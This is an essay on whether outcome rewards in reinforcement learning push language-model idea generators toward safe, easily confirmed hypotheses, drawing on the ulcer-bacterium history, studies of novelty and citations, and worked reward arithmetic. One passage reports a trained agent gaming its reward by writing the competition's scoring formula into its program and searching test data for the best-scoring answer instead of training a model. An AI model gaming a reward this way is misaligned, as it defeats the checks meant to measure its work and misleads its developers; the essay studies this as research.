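# Do Outcome Rewards Push Idea Generators Toward Safe, Easily Confirmed Hypotheses?

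## What an idea generator is and what it means to reward its outcomes

An idea generator is a system, now usually a large language model, that proposes hypotheses or research ideas for someone to test. Its developers can train it on the test results so that it produces more ideas like those that worked and fewer like those that failed. Rewarding the system for being right could lead it to favour small ideas that almost cannot fail and to neglect uncertain ideas that would matter far more.

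One hypothesis in ulcer medicine in the early 1980s was that a new acid-reducing drug would heal duodenal ulcers about as well as the one doctors already prescribed. Few specialists would have doubted it. When researchers compared famotidine, then a new drug of this type, with the older ranitidine, roughly nine in ten patients' ulcers had healed after eight weeks on either drug.

The other hypothesis is that an infection causes ulcers. In 1982 physicians blamed stress and lifestyle, according to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005). Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, the two Australians who later won the Nobel Prize for their work, argued that a bacterium was responsible. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005) report in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* that the Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down an abstract of the main study for its annual conference,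 and that the editor of *The Lancet* had trouble finding reviewers who thought the full paper important. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, turned out to cause more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers. Antibiotics cured ulcers that acid reducers had healed only temporarily.

The drug comparison is a *safe idea*, with a high chance of success and a small benefit. The infection hypothesis is a *bold idea*. Its benefit was enormous, but its *prior probability*, meaning how likely people thought it was before the test, was low. If an idea generator in 1982 had earned a point for each hypothesis that a test supported, it would probably have learned to propose the safe idea, though much depends on what exactly earns the point.

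### How a score changes what a model proposes

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt, so the same prompt can yield a different idea each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The model writes several ideas, some procedure gives each a score (the reward), and the model's parameters are then adjusted to make high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Because all outputs depend on the same parameters, making one idea more probable also makes similar ideas more probable, and over many rounds the model shifts toward whole kinds of idea.

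In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, for example, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had a generator write four ideas for each research goal and a second model score each idea from 0 to 5. They trained the generator with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each output's score with those of the others sampled for the same prompt.

This kind of training can only reward what the model writes, so it can't reward even a very good idea that the model never produces. A generator trained on the gastroenterology of 1982 would rarely, if ever, have produced the infection hypothesis.

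For a scientific hypothesis, the natural source of the score is a test, which compares one of the hypothesis's predictions with data to determine whether the data support it. Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients, with the investigators blinded, and found the bacterium in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer. This supported the claim that the bacterium and ulcers occur together, but showing that the bacterium causes ulcers required treatment studies, in which patients stayed well only if the drugs had eradicated the infection. Anyone who sets up a reward has to decide beforehand which of these results counts as confirmation and earns the point.

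### Why people want outcomes and not opinions

Kale and colleagues note that developers have usually trained and evaluated idea generators on qualities a reader can judge at once, such as novelty, clarity and feasibility. *Judged promise* is a score of this kind, given to an idea by a person or a model before anyone tests it. An *outcome reward* is a score computed from what happened when somebody tested or used the idea.

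Some recent systems use elaborate methods to judge an idea's promise. In *TIGER* (2026), one model rewrites each idea in neutral words so that persuasive phrasing alone isn't rewarded. A separate model of one researcher's taste then scores the idea, and the training subtracts penalties for faults such as incoherence or infeasibility. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) turns blinded critiques of hypotheses into training credit before anyone has completed an investigation, and warns that the resulting numbers are "not the probability that a hypothesis is true".

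*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such judgments are by running 23 existing evaluators on pairs of ideas extracted from real papers. The best evaluator at telling accepted papers' ideas from rejected ones was right 62.8% of the time, and the best at picking the idea from the more-cited paper was right 60.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained for the purpose reached 67.8% and 72.4%, which is a real improvement but still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. Acceptance and citations also reflect how reviewers and later authors responded to a paper, and don't directly measure whether the idea worked.

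The best evidence that an idea's score on paper is separate from whether it works comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), in which researchers carried out ideas about prompting language models. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, had written the others. Reviewers had already scored all of them on paper. The team then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers without telling them the source, so that 24 got an AI idea and 19 a human one. Each researcher had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and spent about 100 hours on average. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

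| Mean score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards, although with 43 projects the final difference is not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups' drops in score is significant on all four measures. For most measures, an idea's score before execution was also a weak predictor of its score afterwards, and the AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to become the less exciting projects.

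The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they saw only the proposal, they tended to assume that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. Once they saw results, they noticed that it barely beat a simple baseline or needed too much computation. The study covers one narrow type of idea, and its "after" scores are still opinions, though better informed. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that judged promise is an adequate training signal.

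Failure is also common. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that many promising-looking ideas in AI research prove ineffective when tried. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that about one in ten of its generated ideas succeeded, and cites another project in which some 5,000 ideas led to 21 innovations.

Rewarding judged promise doesn't necessarily favor bold ideas more than rewarding outcomes does, though. The gastroenterologists who judged the infection hypothesis in 1983 gave it low marks, although it was true. The reviewers of the AI prompting ideas gave high marks to ideas that did not work. Under an outcome reward, the infection hypothesis would at least have scored well once someone had proposed and tested it.

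The main obstacle to outcome rewards is the expense of checking outcomes. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free, but Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) describes feedback in biomedicine as "sparse, delayed, and noisy". Some companies plan to pay for the experiments needed to get more feedback. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the launch statement of Periodic Labs, which is building automated laboratories so that its AI scientists can learn from their own experiments, including the negative results that journals seldom publish.

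### What counts as an outcome

"Outcome" covers at least three different things, and the ulcer hypotheses fare differently under each.

The simplest outcome reward is a *confirmation reward*, which is 1 if the test supports the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. The drug comparison and the Nobel Prize hypothesis earn the same reward if confirmed, but the drug comparison was far more likely to be confirmed. A reward for *testing* well is different. The agents in *Fisher-R1* (2026) are rewarded for reaching the correct conclusion with an accurate p-value (the probability of data at least as extreme if there were no real effect), whether or not that conclusion supports the hypothesis.

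A second possibility is to reward the size of a measured improvement, such as how much faster a program runs or how much more accurate a model becomes. A big success then gets a larger reward than a small one, which ought to help bold ideas, but only if the measure can register the difference. If the measure had been healing after eight weeks, acid reducers would already have scored about nine in ten, so the cure could hardly have looked better. Its advantage was that fewer patients relapsed later.

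Another outcome is uptake by other scientists, which in practice means citations. The infection hypothesis does very well by this measure, since two of Marshall's follow-up papers rank second and third among the ten most cited in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. But citations take too many years to arrive to be used directly as a reward in training. Kale and colleagues therefore sorted computer science papers into five classes by citations per year, trained a model to predict the class from the research goal and the idea, and used its prediction as the reward. The model predicted the right class 48% of the time. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to pick which of the two had more citations. The judge then compared their generator's ideas with each other in a round-robin tournament, and each idea's reward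 was its share of wins.

In both cases, the generated idea was scored before anyone had cited, tested or even read it. Such an "uptake reward" is therefore judged promise, from a judge trained on past outcomes. That training may make it a better judge, but it also carries over whatever citations reflect besides merit. Kale and colleagues list popularity, institutional advantage and the dominance of established approaches among the possible factors.

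### Small, likely and cheap

Discussions of "safe" research tend to conflate three properties, though an idea can have one without the others. An idea is *incremental* if it would add only a little to what people know or can do. It is *easy to confirm* if it has a high prior probability, so that a fair test will most likely support it. It is *easy to carry out* if the test takes little time, money or skill.

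The infection hypothesis was not incremental, and its first audience thought it unlikely. Yet it was quite cheap to test, because Marshall was a trainee physician looking for a research project and the hospital had the endoscopy, silver stain and culture plates the work needed. Other ideas are modest but expensive to test. One AI idea in the 2025 execution study by Si and colleagues was a new way of wording prompts, with a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages and cultural experts to rate the answers. The researcher who received it replaced the human raters with a model.

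Small ideas are not always likely to succeed, either. The *Jr. AI Scientist* developers describe their goal of improving on one given baseline paper as modest, yet about nine in ten ideas did not succeed.

Novelty, meaning distance from earlier work, is another separate property, since an idea can be unlike anything in print and still be pointless. The survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) sensibly has scientists rate a hypothesis separately on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it.

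In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with measured improvement as the reward, and it converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. That result doesn't by itself show that people would have called those ideas likely or unimportant.

### The claim in testable form

*Drift* is a shift during training toward ideas that are safer, smaller or more alike. Put so that someone could check it, the claim has three parts:

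- The ideas become more probable. The average prior probability of the proposed hypotheses rises as training goes on.
- The ideas become less ambitious. The payoff they would bring if they succeeded falls.
- The ideas become more alike. A batch of a given size contains fewer distinct proposals, down to *diversity collapse*, where most outputs are versions of a few ideas.

The claim about probability is the easiest to get wrong, because the success rate can rise whether the generator is picking safer hypotheses or getting better at science. To tell these apart, outsiders have to estimate the prior probability of each hypothesis without knowing the result. If they give later hypotheses the same odds as earlier ones but more of the later ones succeed, the generator has become better at science. If their odds rise in step with the success rate, it has probably just learned to pick safer questions.

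Ambition has to be measured differently, by how large the successes are or by how much experts think a hypothesis would matter if it were true. Averaging over all ideas doesn't work, because the average can rise only because fewer ideas fail. In many fields the payoff is also hard to quantify in advance, and I expect disputes about drift in ambition to be the hardest to settle.

Counting distinct proposals is simpler, and their similarity is at least partly independent of the other properties. A generator can produce a thousand different hypotheses that are all trivial. If one had produced only versions of the infection hypothesis in 1982, it would have been repetitive but bold. Human research communities may face a related problem. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) reports that when scientists learn from theories that appear successful, they explore a narrower range of theories. Even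 when they can tell which theories are best, copying success weeds out the worst ones but doesn't help anyone find a better one.

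## How the payoffs of novel research are spread

Whether a generator should propose safe or bold ideas depends on how often each kind succeeds and how valuable its successes are. Nobody has recorded the prior probabilities of a large sample of real hypotheses, so researchers who study this question use a published paper's novelty as a proxy for how unlikely its hypothesis seemed beforehand. They also can't observe what a result was worth, so they count citations instead. A very novel paper can still test something everyone expects to be true, so this evidence bears on bold ideas only indirectly.

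### Papers that join distant journals

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, treat a discovery as a new combination of existing knowledge and look for such combinations in reference lists. They check every pair of journals a paper cites and count a pair as new if no earlier paper since 1980 cited the two together.

A new pair of journals counts for more if the two tend to be cited alongside different journals. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair by comparing the lists of other journals that papers had cited alongside each one in the preceding three years. Similarity ranges from 0, when the lists have no journals in common, to 1, when they are the same. A paper's novelty score is the sum of 1 minus the similarity over all its new pairs.

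One of their examples is a 2001 paper which showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off. The paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. One new pair was *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The two journals had a similarity of 0.12, so the pair added 0.88 to the paper's novelty score. The paper scored 6.89 in total, which put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty, and it later prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

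To keep out trivial combinations, the team ignored the less-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper repeated it within three years. The repeat condition makes the measure of novelty depend slightly on success, since a combination that nobody reused isn't counted. The results held when the team dropped this condition.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to research articles published in 2001 in every field of the Web of Science, a large index of journals. Only 11% of articles made a new pair, and more than half of those made just one. They call a paper highly novel if its score is in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it has a new pair but a lower score.

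Their figures changed somewhat between the working paper, which Wang and colleagues summarised in 2016, and the published version. The table compares highly novel papers with papers that made no new pair, adjusting for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration.

| Highly novel papers | 2016 working paper | 2017 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Years of citations counted | 14 | 15 |
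| Dispersion of citations | 15% higher | 18% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations | 40% higher | 57% higher |
| Odds of a citation from a top-1% paper | 26% higher | 26% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal | 18% lower | 17% lower |

The 2016 summary reports a sample of 1,056,936 articles. The published version has 661,643 different articles but 1,038,238 observations, because it counts an article once in each of its fields. The 2016 total probably includes the same repeats. The findings also hold for articles in only one field.

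The 18% higher dispersion of highly novel papers would raise the standard deviation of their citations by only about 9% if the mean stayed the same. In the statistical model, the variance of citations is μ + αμ², where μ is the mean and α is the dispersion, and the second term dominates for papers with more than a few citations. Highly novel papers also receive about 16% more citations on average, which raises the standard deviation further.

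Highly novel papers are more likely to land at either end of the citation distribution. Relative to landing in the middle 80%, their odds of being in the top tenth are 18% higher, and their odds of being in the bottom tenth are 15% higher. Moderately novel papers look like a better choice for a cautious scientist, with slightly higher odds of reaching the top tenth and slightly lower odds of falling into the bottom tenth.

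Highly novel papers still rarely become big hits. Without adjustment, 3.1% of them reached the top 1%, compared with 0.9% of papers with no new pair. Much of this threefold difference probably comes from long reference lists, which create more chances for a new pair and are also associated with more citations, so the adjusted figure of 57% is fairer.

The wider spread does not show up reliably in the social sciences or the humanities, which the Web of Science covers less well. Not all earlier studies find that novelty raises the average, either. Wang and colleagues cite Fleming's 2001 work on patents, in which new combinations of technologies earned fewer citations on average but with more variance. The finding that novelty widens the spread is more consistent than the finding that it raises the average.

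### Recognition comes late

The advantage of novel papers takes years to appear. Wang and colleagues identified the top 1% of papers by citations over fifteen periods, ranging from one year to fifteen. The table shows their estimates as odds relative to papers with no new pair.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% lower | 24% lower |
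| 2 | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 9 | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 | 57% higher | 13% higher |

The 2016 summary put the early disadvantage of highly novel papers at three years. In the published estimates, the disadvantage is clear for two years and almost gone by the third. Either way, a reward based on two years of citations would favour less novel papers.

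For example, a 2004 paper introduced a method for slicing and imaging tissue inside an electron microscope, which let researchers automatically trace the connections between individual neurons. Wang and colleagues note in an earlier draft that the paper did not enter the top 1% in biology until 2012.

Most of the eventual success of highly novel papers comes from outside their own field. After 15 years, they had 95% higher odds than ordinary papers of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields. For citations from their own field, they had no advantage, and they were behind for the first several years. This complicates rewarding ideas for their judged promise, because reviewers usually work in the idea's own field.

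Journals seem to add to the problem. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the past two years receive in the current year, which gives editors a reason to avoid papers that take four years to catch on. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether editors do this, reviewers are conservative, or researchers submit their novel papers elsewhere. Publication in weaker journals doesn't explain the whole delay, since novel papers in high-impact journals are also slow to gain citations.

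Novel papers start behind others but overtake them after four years, and a simple difference in quality doesn't explain both facts. Wang and colleagues point out that worse papers would not overtake the rest, and better ones would not start behind. They have no independent measure of quality, so they can't rule out some link between novelty and quality.

### The break-even point for a risky project

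Fifteen-year citation records cover only published papers, but a scientist choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it produces no paper. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) tried to work out how often a risky project in biomedical chemistry must succeed to be worth attempting.

They used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, each tagged with at least two chemicals. From these they built a network that grows year by year, in which a link joins two chemicals once they have appeared in the same paper. They then sorted papers into three strategies:

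- A *repeat* project studies only links that are already in the network.
- A *new* project adds at least one link between chemicals that are already there.
- A *jump* project brings in at least one chemical that no earlier paper in the network had covered.

Papers from 1983 to 2002 received on average 8.38 citations if they were repeat projects, 11.00 if they were new projects and 12.90 if they were jumps. A published jump thus earns about 54% more than a published repeat. But a project that fails earns nothing, so the expected number of citations is the probability of success multiplied by the average for that strategy. A jump matches a repeat when

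p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38,

which gives p(jump) = 0.65 × p(repeat). A jump is worth attempting, for someone who cares only about expected citations, if it succeeds at least 65% as often as a repeat. For a new project the threshold is 76%.

Suppose that 80% of repeat projects lead to a paper. Each project then brings an expected 6.7 citations. A jump would have to succeed 52% of the time to match that, and at a 30% success rate it would bring an expected 3.9. The success rate a jump needs is always 65% of the rate for repeat projects, so in a field where repeat projects succeed 10% of the time, a jump needs to succeed 6.5% of the time.

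Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that real jumps do this well, and conclude that repeating is probably the best strategy for maximising citations. Their conclusion is a judgment, because they had no data on failure. MEDLINE has no abstracts for projects that scientists abandon or that no journal accepts. The 65% threshold is calculated correctly from published papers, but nobody knows whether real jumps fall above or below it.

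The calculation also assumes that all projects require the same resources. If a jump took twice as long as a repeat, it would have to bring twice the citations, and the threshold would rise to 130% of the repeat success rate. The jump would then have to succeed more often than the repeat, so it would no longer be the riskier project.

Scientists' publications are consistent with the view that the risk of novel research isn't worth taking. Of all the links in papers from 1983 to 2008, 85.8% repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for every known one grew from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues fitted a simple model of how scientists choose, and it reproduced the stable shares only if the preference for known links rose sharply over time. Many of the untried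 links are surely pointless or chemically impossible, and failed attempts at them don't appear in the papers, so the figures overstate to some degree how much scientists neglect new links.

Some scientists do take the risk, and Foster and colleagues suggest they do it for fame. The team examined papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. Winners of the most elite prizes, including the Nobel, introduced new chemicals and found new links within clusters of closely related chemicals more often than typical scientists did. The most highly cited papers show a similar pattern. A scientist who values one famous result far above ten ordinary ones may be right to accept a lower average payoff. But prize winners may already have had more money and freedom to take risks, so the comparison doesn't prove that risk-taking won them the prizes.

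Foster and colleagues found that a strategy ten times less common earned about 2.3 more citations on average, and that citations to rare strategies also varied more. But a rare strategy doesn't necessarily test a hypothesis with a low prior probability. For example, a chemist can add an unstudied compound to a standard test and be fairly confident of the result.

### A larger test and a quarrel over measurement

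Xiang, Welke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Distance*, studied the same question using 22,170,033 biomedical papers from 1980 to 2020. To measure novelty, they used the standard subject terms that medical databases assign to each paper, about ten per paper, instead of journals. They calculated the distance between any two terms from papers published in the preceding five years, then found the shortest route through all of a paper's terms. They scored papers with longer routes as more novel.

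More novel papers had more widely spread citations under all five ways of calculating the distances, and were also more likely to reach the top 1%. The wider spread supports the earlier result on a much larger sample, though in a single branch of science. Average citations rose with novelty under four of the distances and fell slightly under the fifth.

The older method scores a paper by the average of the distances between its pairs of terms, or by a value near the top of their range. Xiang and colleagues tried both summaries with each of the five distances. Eight of these ten scores gave the same result as the route. The other two gave the opposite result, with higher-scoring papers *less* likely to reach the top 1%.

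Their explanation is that such summaries depend too much on isolated pairs. They give an example of two papers with four terms each. In the first, every term is 3 units from every other. In the second, the terms lie almost in a line, with steps of 1, 3 and 1, so the two ends are 5 units apart. The average distance is 3 in both papers. The second paper looks more novel when measured by the largest distance (5 against 3). But connecting all the terms takes 9 units in the first paper and only 5 in the second, because the path between the two ends passes through the middle terms.

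A paper can score highly because of one odd pair, even if it doesn't combine its subjects in an unusual way. If such papers are rarely important, higher scores could go with less important papers. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the eight scores that did not reverse have the same weakness. The choice of distance clearly matters too.

Xiang and colleagues also checked their scores against experts' opinions. They matched 172 Nobel Prize-winning papers with other papers from the same journal, year and subject, and tested how well each score separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The averages and near-maximum values did little better than guessing, and the best route score reached 0.59. On a slightly smaller set, with some extra information about each paper, a count of new combinations of phrases in the text reached 0.67 and the best route score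 reached 0.61. For papers that experts had recommended as novel, the route score did slightly better than the phrase count.

A likely reason is that prize-winning work often introduces concepts that have no standard subject term yet. The measures are also designed to capture different things, and none separates acclaimed papers from ordinary ones very well. Any estimate of the benefits of "novelty" applies only to the score used to measure it, and a reward built on that score would miss whatever kinds of novelty the score misses.

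### Which kinds of novelty earn citations

Papers may not be cited mainly for their distance from earlier work. Wu (2025), in *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers*, used language models to summarise the full text of economics papers and placed the summaries in a space where similar papers lie close together. Wu then scored 52,766 papers from 1996 to 2015 on their distance from all earlier work and on their timeliness, meaning how quickly similar papers had accumulated in the years just before they appeared.

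Timeliness was the main predictor of citations, and distance added a modest amount. Distance predicted disruption, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the works it was based on. Timely papers tended not to be distant, since a paper in a crowded area is seldom far from its neighbours. Papers with both qualities were especially likely to be both highly cited and disruptive.

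This matters for idea generators because Kale and colleagues, and Tong and colleagues, trained theirs on predicted citations. If economics is typical, a judge trained this way may learn to prefer ideas in areas that are quickly becoming crowded. Those ideas would be similar to each other, but not necessarily safe in the sense of being likely to succeed.

Citations to articles in the multidisciplinary journal *Nature Communications* vary with the type of novelty their authors claim. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the introductions of 15,322 articles and record whether the authors claimed a new theory, a new method or new results. About 61% claimed only new results, and 37% claimed all three. The results-only papers received about 19% more citations over five years and had 43% higher odds of being in the top 1%. Papers with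 a new method and new results but no new theory did better still, but there were only 41 of them.

This might mean that scientists reward a clear finding more than an ambitious package. The delay might also explain it, because five years is a short time for a new theory to spread. The labels are also based on what authors *said* was new. The journal had already selected all of these papers, so the comparison can't show how an ambitious project compares with a modest one before anyone knows whether either will work.

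*Triadic Novelty* (Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) studied 41,623 articles on charities and nonprofit organisations from 1960 to 2017. It separated papers that introduced a topic new to the field from papers that connected existing but distant topics. Papers that connected distant topics received clearly more citations over five years, while introducing a new topic made no measurable difference by itself. In the fitted model, new topics gained citations only when many later papers took them up, but this interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), so it is only suggestive.

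If this is right, the payoff of a new topic depends heavily on whether other people read the paper, find the topic worth pursuing and have the means to pursue it. The author has little control over this, and an idea generator has none if its proposals are only stored in a file.

None of these studies checked whether the findings were correct. All of them would count a paper as a great success if hundreds of later authors cited it to correct it, and would count a sound result as a failure if doctors used it every day but seldom wrote about it.

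## How the reward rule decides which hypotheses pay

Two hypothetical ideas are enough to compare the rules that turn a test result into a reward. The safe idea has a 0.8 chance of success and is worth 1 if it succeeds. The bold idea has a 0.05 chance and is worth 20. A failed idea is worth 0. The values could be in citations, money or patients cured, as long as both ideas use the same unit.

### A point for being right

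Under a confirmation reward, the safe idea earns 0.8 on average and the bold idea earns 0.05. The reward doesn't depend on the bold idea's value, so raising that value from 20 to 20,000 wouldn't change either average.

A generator that maximises this reward proposes whichever hypothesis is most likely to pass its test, which in the limit is close to a truism. The claim that famotidine heals ulcers about as well as ranitidine might get a reward of 0.8. The claim that famotidine heals more ulcers than no treatment would get more, and the claim that some patients who take famotidine get better would get almost exactly 1.

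The most probable hypothesis is still the best one to propose under GRPO. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, an idealised version of GRPO maximises a rescaled probability of success, and this rescaled value always rises with the probability itself.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about human science in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). If *a* and *b* are two statements, the combined statement "*a* and *b*" says at least as much as *a* alone. It is also at most as probable, because there are more ways for it to be wrong. Writing Ct for content and p for probability,

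Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab), while p(a) ≥ p(ab).

Popper concluded that science can't aim for theories that both say more and are more likely to be true. If scientists wanted high probability, they should "say as little as possible, and preferably utter tautologies only".

We can build up the infection hypothesis in the same way. Suppose someone in 1982 gave a probability of 0.5 that a particular bacterium lives in the stomachs of most ulcer patients. Adding that it causes the ulcers might reduce the probability to 0.15, and adding that antibiotics would cure them might reduce it to 0.12. Under a confirmation reward, the generator's expected reward would be about four times as large if it stopped after the first claim, although the last claim is the one that helps patients.

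Popper's inequality ranks two statements only when one contains the other, so it can't show whether the infection hypothesis has more content than the famotidine comparison. It also doesn't imply that improbable hypotheses are good, since adding a random guess about the weather to the infection hypothesis would also increase its content and lower its probability. Popper valued bold claims because they allow severe tests, but a confirmation reward is the same whether a hypothesis survives a severe test or an easy one. Information-based rewards, which are higher for unexpected results, are meant to correct this.

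Developers can filter out truisms and known facts before testing. The generator's best strategy is then to propose the most probable hypothesis that passes the filter, so filtering limits how trivial the ideas become but doesn't remove the pressure toward safe ones.

### Paying by the size of the success

If the reward equals the payoff, the safe idea earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average and the bold idea earns 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, so the bold idea is now the better one to propose. This holds as long as the bold idea's payoff is above 16, where the averages are equal.

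Maximising average reward is therefore risk-neutral. If the reward for a successful bold idea is 16, the generator has no reason to prefer either idea, although the safe one usually succeeds and the bold one usually fails. If the reward is 20, the best generator would propose only bold ideas. If it is 15, the best generator would propose only safe ones, but solely because bold ideas would be worth less on average.

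Someone who needs a breakthrough may not want a reward that is neutral between safe and bold ideas. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two generators with the same average reward can have very different chances of producing a rare, excellent output. With the bold payoff set at 16, safe and bold ideas earn the same average reward, but a batch of 20 bold ideas has a 64% chance of containing at least one breakthrough, while a batch of 20 safe ideas has no chance. Rewards based on the best idea in a set are designed to reflect this difference.

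Still, indifference to breakthroughs does not in itself push a generator toward safe ideas. If a generator drifts toward safe ideas under a payoff-based reward, even though bold ideas are worth more on average, the drift must have another cause. The reward may understate the value of bold ideas, or the training method may distort the reward's effect.

### How the reward can understate a bold idea

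**Capped payoffs.** Many scores have a maximum. If the maximum is 5, a bold idea that succeeds receives a reward of 5 instead of 20, and its average reward falls from 1.0 to 0.25. In this example, the safe idea has the higher average reward under any cap below 16.

Such caps are common. Kale and colleagues' scores stopped at 5. Tong and colleagues' share of wins stops at 1, whether the winning idea is slightly better than the rest or a thousand times better. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a method that starts at 50% can at most double its accuracy. A pass mark is the extreme case because, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues note, once an output passes a fixed threshold, the training objective doesn't reward improving it further.

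Computing the reward too early can favor safe ideas over bold ones. Suppose all safe successes are visible by the cutoff but only half the bold ones are, and everything still unresolved counts as a failure. The bold idea then earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.0. To match the safe idea, it needs at least 80% of its successes to be visible by the cutoff.

If bold successes take two years to appear on average, with the same chance of appearing each month until they do, the reward window must stay open for about 3.2 years to capture 80% of them. The slow recognition of highly novel papers suggests that delays this long are realistic, at least when the reward depends on citations.

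Leaving unresolved ideas out of the calculation hardly helps if failures show up quickly. Of every 1,000 bold ideas, 950 would have failed, 25 would have visibly succeeded and 25 would be left out as unresolved. The 975 resolved ideas would earn about 0.51 on average, almost the same as before. Developers would have to wait longer or predict the result from early signs, and predicting it would make the reward depend partly on judged promise again.

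Evaluation windows can also be short in computing experiments. In one of their tasks, Si and colleagues tested every proposed change to a language model's training for 25 minutes, so that some runs wouldn't take far longer than others, and computed the reward from the model's error at the end. A change that slows learning at first but produces a better model after two hours would look like a failure.

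A failed test can still be useful, for instance by ruling out a theory that others were about to spend years on. A reward of 0 for failure ignores this, and bold ideas lose more because they fail more often. Suppose the reward for a successful bold idea is 15, so that its expected reward is 0.75, compared with 0.8 for the safe idea. If each failure taught scientists something worth 0.1, the true expected values would be 0.845 for the bold idea and 0.82 for the safe one, so a reward of 0 for failure would favor the less valuable idea. In the main example, the bold idea is ahead either way.

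An idea can also earn 0 because nobody tested it properly. If a programming mistake crashes the tests for half of the bold ideas, the average reward for bold ideas falls from 1.0 to 0.5, even though the crashes don't show whether the affected ideas were good.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025), an agent learned to write programs for data-science competitions. Initially, a program that failed at the last step earned no more than one that could not load the data. Under this reward rule, the agent stopped training models in a task that required it to pick out the phrases that conveyed a tweet's sentiment. Instead, it wrote the competition's scoring formula into its program and used it to search the test tweets for the best-scoring phrase.

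Their remedy was partial credit. A program that failed completely received −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it had completed, such as loading the data or building a model. This helps an agent learn to carry out difficult ideas, but it doesn't reward the agent for what it learns from a properly run test when the hypothesis turns out to be false.

**Higher cost per trial.** If a bold idea costs twice as much to test as a safe one, it earns 0.5 per unit of cost, against 0.8 for the safe idea. The two break even when the bold idea costs 25% more. When the cost is real and the budget is fixed, choosing the safe idea is sensible, so a preference for ideas that cost less to test isn't necessarily a mistake.

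Cost can also distort training when nobody has decided to include it in the reward. Yang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which many programs run at once and the model learns from each result as it arrives. In a period of length T, the number of results from one kind of idea is roughly

probability of proposing it × T ÷ time per test.

If bold tests take ten times as long, the model receives a tenth as many bold results as it would if all tests took equally long. In the two-idea example, with rewards measured against the correct average, this alone would only slow the shift toward bold ideas, because each bold result would still move the model toward them on average. But slow tests are also more likely to run out of time and count as failures, which can shift the model toward safe ideas instead.

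In one competition, the average running time of the agent's programs fell sharply during training. The agent settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher. Yang and colleagues attribute this both to time limits, which stop some slow programs before they return a result, and to fast programs returning more results than slow ones. They multiply each update by the time its test took, which corrects for the difference in the number of results but can't recover the results of tests that never finished.

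### Successes that never turn up

Even a reward that measures every payoff correctly can miss rare successes. Suppose the generator writes 128 ideas in each round, the number Si and colleagues used in their language-model task, and each idea has a one in ten chance of being bold. The chance that a given idea is a bold success is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The chance that the whole batch contains no bold success is

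0.995¹²⁸ ≈ 0.53.

In about 53% of batches, every bold idea fails, so bold ideas look worthless. The other 47% contain at least one large success, and the average over many batches still correctly favours bold ideas.

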